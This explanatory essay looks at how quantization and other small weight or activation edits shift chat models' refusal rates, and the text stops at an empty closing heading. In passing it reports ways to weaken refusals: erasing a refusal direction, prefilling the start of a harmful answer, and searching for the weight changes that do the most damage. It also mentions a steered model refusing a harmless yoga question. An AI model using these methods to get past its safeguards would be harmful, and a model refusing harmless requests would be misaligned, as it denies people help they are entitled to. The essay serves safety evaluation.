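# How many small changes to a language model can add up to a directional shift in its behavior

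## The changes in question and how a chat model comes to refuse

A language model is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large set of stored numbers, called weights. A small chat model has about three billion of them. Developers train the model and test it, including whether it refuses requests for help with something harmful. Other people then alter the model to make it smaller, adapt it to a task or adjust its manner. Most of these alterations change each weight very little. Their effect on safety depends on whether the small changes together push the model's behavior in one direction.

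The most familiar case is a model running on a laptop. The developer tested the model with each weight stored in 16 bits, but the laptop runs a copy with only 4 bits per weight, enough for sixteen distinct values. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) describes how a third party usually makes this copy, often with a single command. The copy takes up about a quarter of the space and is nearly as capable, and people usually check only its capability. Many users get the smaller copy without choosing it. According to Google's guide to running its Gemma models on a laptop, the program Ollama downloads a 4-bit Gemma 2 by default. Ollama's page for the later Gemma 3 lists 33.7 million downloads but doesn't break them down by precision.

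A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vectors by matrices of weights and adds the result to its input. The vectors passing through the layers are the model's activations. Unlike the weights, they change with the prompt. A perturbation is any change to the weights or activations, whatever its cause, and a build is one altered copy of a model.

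### Four kinds of change

**Quantization** rounds the weights to a coarse grid. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes how this works in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers. The program divides each matrix into small blocks and gives each block its own grid. One of its simpler formats uses blocks of 32 weights. It stores a scale *s* and an offset *m* for each block, and a whole number *q* from 0 to 15 for each weight. The program then calculates each weight as *s* × *q* + *m*.

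Suppose the weights in a block run from −0.12 to 0.18. Sixteen evenly spaced values cover that range in fifteen steps of 0.02, so *s* is 0.02 and *m* is −0.12. A weight of 0.053 lies 8.65 steps above the bottom of the grid, so the program rounds it to 9 steps and reads it back as 0.06. The rounding error, the quantized value minus the original, is +0.007. A neighboring weight of 0.047 lies 8.35 steps up, so it is rounded to 8 and read back as 0.04, with an error of −0.007. One unusually large weight makes the steps coarser for its whole block, which is why smaller blocks tend to give more accurate copies. They also take more space, since every block needs its own scale and offset. The main 4-bit format in Kaya's experiments uses blocks of 64 weights and takes 4.5 bits per weight, while blocks of 32 take 5.

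The example uses round-to-nearest, the simplest method. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (Xu, 2026) compares two common alternatives, AWQ and GPTQ, which first run sample text through the model. AWQ finds the columns of a weight matrix that multiply large activations, scales those columns up before rounding, and scales the activations down to match, so that rounding causes less error where the activations are large. GPTQ rounds a matrix one column at a time and, after each column, adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error. Both round weights to a grid much like the one above, but the resulting grid points can differ.

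GGUF is llama.cpp's file format. Its newer "k-quants" gather weights into super-blocks of 256, split these into smaller groups, and often quantize the scales as well. A label such as Q4_K_M means 4 bits, k-quant, medium variant. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) treats GGUF k-quants, AWQ and GPTQ as the mainstream for models that people run themselves.

**Pruning** sets some of the weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The simplest rule removes the weights closest to zero. The error on a pruned weight is its original value with the sign reversed, so the model and the rule determine the pattern of errors.

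**Low-rank fine-tuning**, usually called LoRA, trains the model further without changing the original weights. It adds to a weight matrix the product of two thin matrices, one tall and narrow, the other short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, the thinnest possible pair has 8,192 numbers to train. Their product can alter every entry, but the changes are not independent, because each row of changes is a multiple of the same row. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* that a pair this thin was enough to train refusal into a model with 14 billion weights.

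**Activation edits** leave the weights unchanged and alter the model's activations as it runs. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that uses pairs of prompts differing only in the answer letter at the end, where one answer displays a trait and the other its opposite. The experimenter averages the difference in activations over many pairs to get a steering vector, multiplies it by a chosen strength, and adds it to the activations at one or more layers, at every token position the edit covers. The experimenter chooses the direction deliberately but may not intend its effects on refusal.

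### How a refusal arises

A model writes its reply one token at a time. After the last layer, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Most of the experiments on refusal use greedy decoding, in which the program appends the top-scoring token to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

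Suppose a prompt asks for something harmful, and the two leading candidates for the first token are "I", which would begin "I cannot help with that", with a score of 11.2, and "Sure", with a score of 10.9. The margin is the difference between the scores, 0.3, which makes "I" about 1.35 times as probable as "Sure". A perturbation that lowers the first score by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2 changes the margin to −0.1, and the reply now opens with "Sure". If the margin had been 5, the reply would still have opened with "I" after the same perturbation. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of a small model that picks among fixed options, similarly measures the margin after compression for whichever option the original model preferred, so a negative margin means the decision changed.

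Changed decisions cluster where margins are small. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examined reward models, which score the answers of other models, in 30 combinations of model and quantization method. In every combination, at least 88.9% of the changed decisions had an original margin less than twice the typical disturbance from quantization.

For refusals, the margins that matter most are those at the very start of the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then took the model's base version, which had no safety training, and forced its replies to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Conversely, when they supplied the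 first few tokens of a harmful answer, safety-trained models continued it more often as the supplied part grew, from almost never to over half the time. Safety training had mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens and left the later ones much as they were. The experiments are two years old and the models older, but *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats this as established for current models.

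A perturbation may therefore undo or cause a refusal by changing only one or two early tokens, if those tokens were only slightly more likely than the alternatives. The model then continues the reply from the changed tokens.

One can also look for refusal earlier in the computation, in the activations. The standard method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran a chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at each layer, at token positions just after the instruction. For each layer and position, they subtracted the mean activation over the harmless set from the mean over the harmful set. The refusal direction is the resulting vector that best controlled refusal on further prompts.

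In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights, erasing that direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction is useful for studying small perturbations because it reduces thousands of activation values to one number, the distance along the vector, which researchers can compare before and after a change.

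The "single direction" of the 2024 title has not held up as a full description. According to *Minionese* (2026), later work found families of directions that can each control refusal, and found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle, and several pairs were close to 0. Yet adding any of the eleven raised refusals in nearly the same way, on both harmful and harmless prompts, and the refusals differed mostly in style. Erasing directions had less uniform effects. With the safety direction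 erased, the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that called for a refusal on other grounds, such as missing information. The difference of means is therefore best treated as a useful gauge, and a perturbation may well change refusals in a way it doesn't measure.

### Counting what changed

Suppose someone puts the same 100 harmful prompts to a model and to a 4-bit build of it, and gets this:

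| | Build refuses | Build complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Original complies | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Ten prompts have a different outcome, so the churn is 10%. The compliance rate is 40% in both, so the shift, the net change in the rate, is zero. If eight refusals had turned into compliance and two had gone the other way, churn would still be 10%, but the shift would be +6 percentage points. Comparing only the rates misses the churn. Someone who looks at a handful of changed answers may instead mistake churn for a shift. This second mistake is probably more common, since a single refusal that has turned into a harmful answer looks like proof of a shift.

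Results from real builds are close to those in the table. Kaya tested an 8-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B, a much gentler change than 4 bits, on 562 harmful requests, with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already filled in. The judged outcome changed on 10.1% of prompts, but the rate of harmful replies fell by only 1.2 points, which is within the range of chance. Repeating 100 prompts on the unaltered weights gave identical text every time, so variation between runs did not cause the changes. Kaya's explanation is that many of these replies have thin margins, so even a slight disturbance can change one of the first tokens, and the reply may then become a refusal or an answer. *The Vulnerability Window* reports an even clearer case, in which a model judges which of two answers is better. Rounding the model to 4 bits changed 6.37% of its verdicts, 94 in one direction and 96 in the other,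 and accuracy moved by 0.07 points.

People normally check a compressed model for likelihood loss, the drop in the probability that the build gives to some reference text, rather than for shift or churn. llama.cpp's documentation lists perplexity as a usual measure. Perplexity puts the same quantity on another scale, rising as the probability of the text falls. For Llama-3.1-8B, Kurt found that the Q4_K_M format cut the file from about 15 GiB to under 5 while perplexity rose only from 7.32 to 7.56. Kaya used the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts as the reference text. The default 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B gave each token about 4% less probability on average, and that of Qwen2.5-3B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, about 13% less. For the 8-bit builds of both, the loss was zero to three decimals.

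That last figure is best read alongside the 10.1% churn of the 8-bit Llama. Likelihood loss is an average over many tokens of ordinary text, while a refusal can depend on one or two tokens at the start of a reply to an unusual prompt. A good average therefore does not show whether the model still handles those tokens the same way. Kadadekar notes that people often screen quantized models on quality first and test safety directly only later, if at all.

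### Three open questions

A 4-bit build of a model with three billion weights contains about three billion rounding errors. To a first approximation, the margin on a given prompt moves by a weighted sum of these errors, so the size of the shift depends on whether the terms in that sum cancel or add up.

If the refusal rate changes, the particular pattern of errors could be responsible, or any perturbation of that size might have had the same effect. Counting refusals before and after cannot distinguish these explanations without also measuring the average effect of random perturbations of the same size. A shift is directional, in the strict sense, if it exceeds that average and has a consistent sign.

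Round-to-nearest has a per-weight error bound, which guarantees that no single weight has moved by more than a stated amount. In the example above, that amount is half a step, or 0.01. Anyone who has both files can verify this. The remaining question is whether the bound also determines how far the refusals can move.

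## When small errors cancel and when they add up

Take one prompt and one margin, such as the one between "I" and "Sure" at the start of the reply. Let *g*ᵢ be the margin's sensitivity to weight *i*, meaning how far the margin moves per unit of change in that weight, and let *e*ᵢ be the error on the weight. If the errors are small enough for each to act as though the others were absent, their effects simply add:

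change in margin ≈ *g*₁*e*₁ + *g*₂*e*₂ + … = Σ *g*ᵢ*e*ᵢ

This is the first-order approximation from calculus. *Improving Post Training Neural Quantization* (2020) applies it to a network's loss, the quantity that training reduces. A language model's loss is high when the model gives real text a low probability. Xu uses the same expansion to show that a weight's sensitivity is the activation it multiplies, times the effect of that layer's output on the final result. The sensitivity therefore changes with the prompt, and it can be positive for one weight and negative for its neighbor.

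A term in the sum is positive when the error and the sensitivity have the same sign, and negative when they have opposite signs. With a billion terms, the total depends far more on how often the signs match than on any single error.

### A billion weights, three cases

Suppose a model has *N* = 10⁹ weights, all with sensitivities of the same size *g*, some positive and some negative. The errors are spread evenly between −*h* and +*h*, where *h* is half a grid step.

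If the errors are independent and average zero, most of the sum cancels. Each error has a standard deviation of *h*/√3, and the variances of independent terms add, so the sum has a standard deviation of *gh*√(*N*/3), or about 18,000 *gh*. The average term has a size of *gh*/2, so a billion terms have the net effect of about 37,000 terms that all have the same sign.

If every error also has a tiny component, *c* × *h*, whose sign matches that weight's sensitivity, the random parts still cancel, but the added components all push the margin the same way and contribute *gchN* in total. This total equals the standard deviation of the random parts when *c* = 1/√(3*N*), which is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. In the earlier example *h* was 0.01, so the added component would be 0.00000018 per weight. The same effect occurs if about 500,018,000 errors match the sign of their sensitivity and 499,982,000 oppose it.

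In the extreme case, full alignment, every error keeps its size but has the same sign as its sensitivity. The sum is then *ghN*/2, about 27,000 times the standard deviation for random errors. If every error were also as large as the limit *h* allows, the sum would double.

| Errors | Typical change in the margin | For 10⁹ weights |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, zero average | *gh*√(*N*/3) | 18,000 *gh* |
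| Shared component of *c* × *h* | *gchN* on top of the random part | 18,000 *gh* if *c* = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| All signs matched | *ghN*/2 | 500,000,000 *gh* |

With four times as many weights of the same sensitivity, the random change doubles and the other two quadruple.

If random errors typically move a margin by 0.2, for example, a shared component of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ of *h* moves it by another 0.2, and one of 10⁻⁴ moves it by about 1.1, enough to overturn many close decisions. Full alignment would move it by about 5,500, which is too large to be realistic for a difference between two token scores. The approximation would fail long before that, so the figure is only an upper bound. The gap between aligned and random errors is smaller when the margin is more sensitive to some weights than to others. If only a million of the billion weights affected the margin, full alignment would give about 870 times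 the random standard deviation, and the shared component would have to be about thirty times larger to match the effect of the random errors.

Small changes add up when the sign of each change matches the sign of the sensitivity to that weight. Changes that all have the same sign can still cancel. Suppose a faulty rounding routine raised every weight by the full *h*. If the sensitivities are positive and negative in no particular pattern, the terms largely cancel and the typical change is *gh*√*N*, only 1.7 times the random case. The routine would do far more damage if most of the sensitivities shared a sign.

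### How well the random case describes real errors

This arithmetic also applies to another kind of rounding, which a computer does as it adds up a long list of products. The classical worst-case bound on that error grows in proportion to the number of terms, *n*. An old rule of thumb replaces *n* with √*n*, and according to *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021), Higham and Mary turned it into a rigorous bound by assuming that the rounding errors are independent and average zero. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026), which concerns tests for low-precision programs on graphics chips, reports that √*n* growth matches observed errors far better than *n*.

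These assumptions can fail. Ipsen and Zhou (2019), in *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products*, derived a bound of this kind that assumed independence, but in their numerical tests the actual error exceeded it for long lists of non-negative numbers. They quote the mathematician Peter Henrici, who warned in 1963 that local errors are sometimes clearly dependent and that it is hard to determine when they are not. *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) adds that the errors may not average to zero in practice.

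Random and systematic errors can also occur together. Stochastic rounding rounds a number up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average error is zero. Hardware that uses only a few random bits can't match those probabilities exactly. *Probabilistic error analysis of limited-precision stochastic rounding* (2024) derives an error bound for this case with two terms, one growing as √*n* for the random choices and one growing as *n* for the bias from the inexact probabilities. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) finds a similar split for a neuron whose stored weights undergo random bit flips. These flips lower a large positive number on average, so they create bias as well as scatter, and the neuron's expected squared error has a term for each.

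When many small errors are independent, their combined effect on a decision's margin follows a bell curve. A decision whose margin equals one standard deviation of that effect should therefore flip about 16% of the time, and one at two standard deviations about 2%. *The Vulnerability Window* tested this curve on quantized reward models that output a single score, and the curve predicted somewhat more flips than occurred. It did badly for some models that judge answers in words. For a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 23.6% of verdicts would change, but 37.6% did. Many of those changes came at margins of three to five standard deviations, where a bell curve allows almost none, so something other than simple independent noise was moving those margins.

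Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared random changes to a model's weights with the most damaging changes they could find. They added Gaussian noise to the weights of three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights and reran tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Scores hardly moved until the noise reached a certain level, and then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that noise of 0.01 per weight leaves the safety score unchanged in over 90% of random directions. They then used optimization to search for the most damaging change of the same total size. In that direction, every score collapsed at the smallest step they tried.

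The contrast fits the arithmetic, but neither half describes rounding very well. Nobody optimizes rounding errors to damage a model's refusals. The safety test used only openly harmful requests, which these models probably refuse by wide margins, so the result is weak evidence of how random noise affects closer decisions.

### Three meanings of "directional"

People use "directional" to mean three things. The first is **biased error**, where the errors do not average to zero. This can be checked by subtracting one weight file from the other, without running the model. The second is error with a **component along a behavior's direction**, so that Σ *g*ᵢ*e*ᵢ has the same sign on most prompts where the behavior is relevant. Checking this requires the sensitivities as well as the errors. The third is a **change in the behavior's rate**, measured by counting the replies that show the behavior.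 The directional shift defined earlier is a change of this third kind that also passes a comparison with random perturbations.

Biased errors, a push along a behavior's direction, and a change in the behavior's rate do not guarantee one another. Biased errors may cancel when some weights have positive sensitivity and others negative. Errors that average zero may still push along the behavior's direction if the positive ones fall mostly on weights with positive sensitivity and the negative ones on weights with negative sensitivity. That push does not change the rate if every prompt's margin is too wide for it to cross. The rate can also change without a push. If more prompts start close to the threshold on one side than on the other, random movements carry more of them across from that side.

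### One draw and many

Randomly generated errors are fixed once drawn, so Σ *g*ᵢ*e*ᵢ has the same value for a given prompt on every run. Prompts with similar sensitivities also move together, so a single random draw can raise or lower refusals across a whole test set. Averaging this effect away requires new draws of the errors, because more prompts of the same kind would shift in the same direction.

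*Bits or permutations?* (2026) compares 4-bit rounding with unstructured noise of the same power in small models that choose among listed options. A model with 0.6 billion weights got 35.1% of questions right after rounding, 38.6% with one draw of noise, and 33.4% with a second draw. Rounding looks harmful compared with the first draw, by a statistically significant 3.4 points, but slightly helpful compared with the second. The significance test shows that two particular builds differ on these questions, but it can't show that rounding differs from noise in general. Kaya saw a similar spread in refusals, where single random draws moved Llama-3.2-3B by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, although six draws averaged close to zero.

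In the worked example, the chance match between a billion independent errors and the sensitivities is typically as large as a shared component of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ of *h*, so one draw is poor evidence of a systematic effect. Averaging over 100 draws cuts the chance part to a tenth and leaves any systematic part unchanged.

Round-to-nearest always gives the same errors for the same model, so experimenters can redraw only the controls. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) adds three draws of Gaussian noise matched in size to the real errors. In separate controls, it shuffles the real errors within groups of 64 weights or reverses all their signs. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the errors but separates each one from the sensitivity it was paired with. Reversal changes the sign of every term in the sum, so if the first-order formula holds, the margin should move equally far in the opposite direction.

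### The same argument for images, in 2014

The idea that tiny aligned changes add up became well known through image classifiers, which could misclassify a picture after changes too small for a person to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that linearity was enough to cause this, although researchers had suspected the networks' extreme nonlinearity. A unit in a network multiplies *n* inputs by *n* weights and adds the products. If each input changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the unit's output grows by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. The total therefore grows with *n* even though the size of each change stays the same. Quantization changes the weights instead of the inputs, but the same arithmetic applies.

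They turned this into an attack that needs one gradient calculation and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the model's error. Changing each pixel by the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to change a large network's classification of a photograph. A simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% wrong when the attack moved each pixel by a quarter of its range.

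Random noise behaved differently because its expected product with any fixed set of weights is zero. One network misclassified 89.4% of the attack images. Training it on images with random noise left its error rate on them at 86 to 90%, while training it on attack images cut the rate to 17.9%.

The linear explanation was too simple for deep networks. It implies that, in a network that is exactly linear within separate regions of its input, an image and its altered version lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined such networks and found that the path between the two images crossed many regions, more than a path in a random direction did. Aligned changes do accumulate, but the first-order formula may be least accurate in the aligned direction.

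### Where the first-order picture fails

The next term in the expansion is ½ Σ *H*ᵢⱼ*e*ᵢ*e*ⱼ, summed over all pairs of weights, where the curvature *H*ᵢⱼ is how much the sensitivity to one weight changes as the other moves. Doubling every error quadruples this term, and reversing the sign of every error leaves it unchanged. Independent errors don't fully cancel in this term because the squares *e*ᵢ² are all positive. Near a minimum of the loss, the curvature is mostly positive too, so the squared terms grow in proportion to *N*, and almost any large random perturbation makes the model worse at predicting text. The curvature of a margin can be positive or negative.

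Most quantization methods keep only this second-order term. *Align, Then Correct* (2026) explains that they assume training has converged, which would make the average gradient of the loss, and therefore the first-order term, close to zero. *SignRoundV2* (2025) argues that this assumption fails when quantization causes a large loss.

*First-Order Error Matters* (Zheng, Qin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) raises a more specific objection. After GPTQ has compensated for rounding several columns, the remaining columns have drifted from their trained values, so the gradient there may not be near zero. The paper's method estimates this gradient from the drift and corrects for it. For Llama3-8B at 3 bits, this lowered perplexity from GPTQ's 9.86 to 8.32, compared with 6.13 for the original model. At 4 bits, perplexity was 6.54 with either method.

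The result supports a fairly narrow claim. Zheng and colleagues still assume the gradient is zero at the original weights, and they apply only a tenth of the correction their formula gives. The full correction raised perplexity to 10.37, which is worse than GPTQ without the correction.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral*, measured how much the Taylor expansion underestimates the rise in loss from quantization. When they quantized Llama 3.2 1B to 4 bits, the first-order term predicted a rise of 0.0009, but the loss actually rose by 0.10. The prediction came close only when they shrank the quantization errors to a thousandth of their original size. Their estimate of the second-order term was also tiny, so they concluded that the whole expansion is accurate only very near the original weights.

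On a simpler reading of the paper's own numbers, the fault seems to lie in its estimate of the curvature, not in the expansion. The part that the first-order term misses is about 0.000009 at a hundredth of the real error, 0.0009 at a tenth and 0.099 at full size. It grows about a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in the error, as a second-order term should.

These results all concern the loss averaged over a lot of text. Training drives the gradient of that average toward zero, but it doesn't necessarily do the same for the margin between "I" and "Sure" on one prompt. The first-order term can therefore be negligible for the loss but still dominate the change in refusals. Kaya's measurements of Llama-3.2-3B are consistent with this. Doubling the real rounding error multiplied the likelihood loss by about six, while the shift in compliance grew roughly in proportion to the error.

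## How undirected noise can shift a decision one way

Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests, and a perturbation flips each decision with a probability of 4%. On average, 3.8 of the 95 refusals turn into compliance, and 0.2 of the 5 compliant replies turn into refusals. The refusal rate falls to 91.4%, even though both kinds of decision are equally likely to flip. Nineteen of every twenty changes go toward compliance because refusals were nineteen times as common.

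The same perturbation would raise a refusal rate from 5% to 8.6% and leave a rate of 50% unchanged. Safety tests mostly use requests that a model should refuse and usually does, so undirected noise can look like a change that specifically reduces refusal.

In practice the two sides rarely flip at the same rate. *The Vulnerability Window* gives counts for a reward model with 0.6 billion weights, which chose the better of two answers in 87.5% of 2,985 pairs. Simple 4-bit rounding flipped about 10% of the right choices (258) and 30% of the wrong ones (110). Wrong choices were three times as likely to flip, but right choices were seven times as common, so accuracy fell by 5 points. Predicting the shift requires knowing how many decisions of each kind lie close enough to the threshold for the noise to flip them.

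### The slope at the threshold

Let *m* be a prompt's margin, positive when the model refuses, and let *f*(*m*) be the density of margins, meaning how thickly the prompts are spread around the value *m*. Let *F*(*m*) be the share of prompts with margins below *m*. The refusal rate is then 1 − *F*(0). If a perturbation adds *e* to every margin, the model refuses wherever *m* was above −*e*, and the new rate is

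1 − *F*(−*e*) ≈ 1 − *F*(0) + *e f*(0) − (*e*²/2) *f*′(0)

Now let *e* vary from prompt to prompt, unrelated to the margin, with an average of zero and a variance of *s*². Averaging removes the term in *e* and leaves

change in refusal rate ≈ −(*s*²/2) *f*′(0)

If *e* is instead the same small offset *b* on every prompt, the term in *e* dominates:

change in refusal rate ≈ *b f*(0)

The slope *f*′(0) is positive when prompts are denser just on the refusing side of the threshold than just on the complying side. Noise then moves more prompts from refusal to compliance than the reverse. The overall refusal rate doesn't appear in the formula, so a model could refuse 95% of requests and show no shift from small noise if the few prompts near the threshold were spread evenly around it.

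If the margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.645 and a standard deviation of 1, for example, the refusal rate is 95%.

| Change to the margins | Refusal rate | Rate with every sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, standard deviation 0.3 | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.6 | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Offset of −0.3 | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Offset of −0.6 | 85.2% | 98.8% |

Doubling the noise roughly quadruples its effect on the rate, and reversing it makes no difference. An offset has a much larger effect for its size. That effect grows roughly in proportion to the offset, and reversing the offset raises refusals. Reversing every rounding error, one of the controls described earlier, therefore helps distinguish an offset from noise. Kaya found that the shift in compliance grew roughly in proportion to the rounding error, which also looks more like the effect of an offset than of noise.

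With the smaller noise, about 1.7% of prompts go from refusal to compliance and 0.9% go the other way, so churn is 2.6% and the shift is only 0.8 points. When noise is small, churn grows in proportion to *s* and the shift in proportion to *s*², so it mostly produces churn.

In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) applies the same reasoning to the number of bits. Removing one bit doubles the step of the grid, which quadruples the variance of the noise. As long as the noise is small, the excess over the original rate should also quadruple. A behavior whose margins are all wide should barely change. If every margin is at least four times the standard deviation of the noise, fewer than 1 decision in 30,000 flips. Ferrara found that Qwen3.6-27B refused about 98% of openly harmful requests at both 5.2 and 2.8 bits per weight. This is consistent with wide margins, but Ferrara did not measure them.

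Noise should also mostly amplify failures a model already has, since a decision with a thin margin flips to the option that was already close behind. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) tested this on models that call software tools. The distribution of failures was nearly the same before and after quantization, with a correlation of 0.97, and only 0.18% of the failures were new. Gemma-4 already invented plausible but nonexistent tools in 649 cases at full precision, and quantization magnified that tendency. Qwen-3.6 had only 9 violations of the tool format before quantization.

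### One set of errors, many prompts

The noise formula treats *e* as drawn independently for each prompt. In a real build, all prompts share one set of weight errors, and similar prompts get similar values of *e*.

If the disturbances on any two prompts have a correlation of *ρ*, they all share a component with variance *ρs*². Within one build, this component acts as an offset of typical size *s*√*ρ*. In the example with noise of 0.3, a correlation of only 0.06 gives an offset of about 0.07, which moves the refusal rate up or down by roughly 0.8 points. This is as large as the average effect of the noise, so the total shift could be zero in one build and twice the expected size in another.

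The formula still holds on average over many random draws of the weight errors, because the total variance is the same. But in a single build, a chance offset can make the shift much larger than the formula's value.

Offsets shared by many prompts can be large. Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Cross-Precision Transfer, Non-Local Context, and Capacity-Readout Boundaries of Scale Calibration*, studied 3-bit builds of Qwen3-1.7B on four-option questions. In chat format, the builds agreed with their full-precision reference only about 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Much of the disagreement came from a fixed preference among the four answer positions, regardless of the question. Cao and Xiao used some of the questions to estimate this preference as one number per position, then subtracted those numbers from the scores on the rest, which raised agreement to about 57%.

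### What quantization does to margins

Some measurements suggest that the disturbance from compression has no direction. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examined two models that fill in several tokens at once, with weights and activations quantized to 4 bits. Where the leading token led by less than 0.1, quantization changed the choice 47% of the time in one model and 51% in the other, close to a coin toss. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) compared standard compression methods with Gaussian noise that disturbed the output probabilities by the same amount. For most methods, an index of how strongly the disturbance affects decision margins was between 0.915 and 1.005 times its value for the noise.

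Both results measure how often decisions change, pooled over all kinds of token. A consistent push toward one word, such as "Sure", could cancel against pushes elsewhere and leave these figures unchanged, so they can't rule out a consistent shift toward or away from refusal.

A more detailed approach is to fit a line to margins before and after quantization. According to *Sirius-Tiamat*, Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama proposed in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (August 2026) that

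new margin ≈ *c* × old margin + *b*

with *c* usually below one, and used the fit to predict flip rates in 16 language models.

Shrinkage alone changes no decision, because a positive margin multiplied by 0.6 is still positive, but it amplifies the effect of noise. Adding noise of size *s* to the shrunken margins has the same effect on decisions as adding noise of size *s*/*c* to the originals, so a *c* of 0.6 multiplies the noise-driven shift by about 2.8. The direction of the shift still depends on the slope at the threshold. Typically, a model that mostly refuses would refuse less, and one that mostly complies would refuse more. A negative *b*, by contrast, lowers refusals in both models.

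*The Vulnerability Window* fitted the same line to reward models, where a positive margin means a correct choice. Simple 4-bit rounding shrank the margins of the 0.6-billion-weight model by about 41%, with an offset near zero. Yet adding *c* and *b* to a plain noise model improved predictions on new pairs in only 17 of 30 combinations of model and method, little better than chance. The direction of the shift also varied. Under a common 4-bit format, when the wrong answers were persuasive, models of one family lost 73 correct choices and gained 35, while models of another family lost 13 and gained 41. An offset or a different spread of margins around zero could explain the reversal.

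Shrinkage from both sides also appears in speaker verification, where a program compares two recordings and accepts them as the same person if their similarity score exceeds a threshold. In *On Low-Bit Quantization Errors in Speaker Verification*, Leguillier, Matrouf and colleagues (2026) found that at 2 bits the scores of matching pairs drifted down and those of non-matching pairs drifted up. At that precision, in the smaller of their two networks, 24% of the decisions within 0.01 of the threshold changed from right to wrong, compared with 3.4% at distances of 0.05 to 0.1 and 0.016% beyond that. At 4 bits, the figure was 20% within 0.01 of the threshold and 0.14% at 0.05 to 0.1. The closest decisions were unstable at both precisions, but the stronger noise at 2 bits also changed more of the decisions further away. Leguillier and colleagues retrained the networks at low precision, so the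 drift may come partly from the retraining.

*Sirius-Tiamat* reports a different pattern. For its model of 421 million weights, the study fitted the line on half of 1,494 synthetic items and predicted the share of changed decisions on the other half, with these results for rounding in groups of 32 weights:

| Bits | Slope *c* | Offset *b* | Spread around the line | Decisions changed | Predicted |
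|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 1.01 | −0.10 | 0.74 | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 15.3% | 13.7% |

The slope stays close to one while the offset falls and the noise grows, so *Sirius-Tiamat* describes the damage as a downward shift rather than shrinkage toward zero.

This offset, however, differs from the *b* in the threshold formula. *Sirius-Tiamat* measures margins for the original model's preferred option, so every original margin is positive and a fall of 0.43 weakens every decision. In a model that either refuses or complies, the same pattern would pull both refusals and compliant replies toward the threshold, as shrinkage does. Even without noise, though, this kind of offset overturns every decision with a margin below 0.43, whereas shrinkage alone overturns none.

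Undirected noise may produce part of the offset. The margin compares the preferred option with the best of the others, and when noise disturbs several of those others, the highest of them tends to rise. The way *Sirius-Tiamat* stores probabilities also caps margins at about 9.2, so margins at the cap can only fall. *HiFA4* (2026), which tests 4-bit arithmetic in the layers that relate tokens to one another, likewise found smaller gaps between the top two options, even on questions that the model still answered correctly. Neither the margin nor this gap has a fixed direction, so finding a push toward compliance requires measuring refusal minus compliance with the same sign on every prompt.

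### Random noise in a chat model's weights

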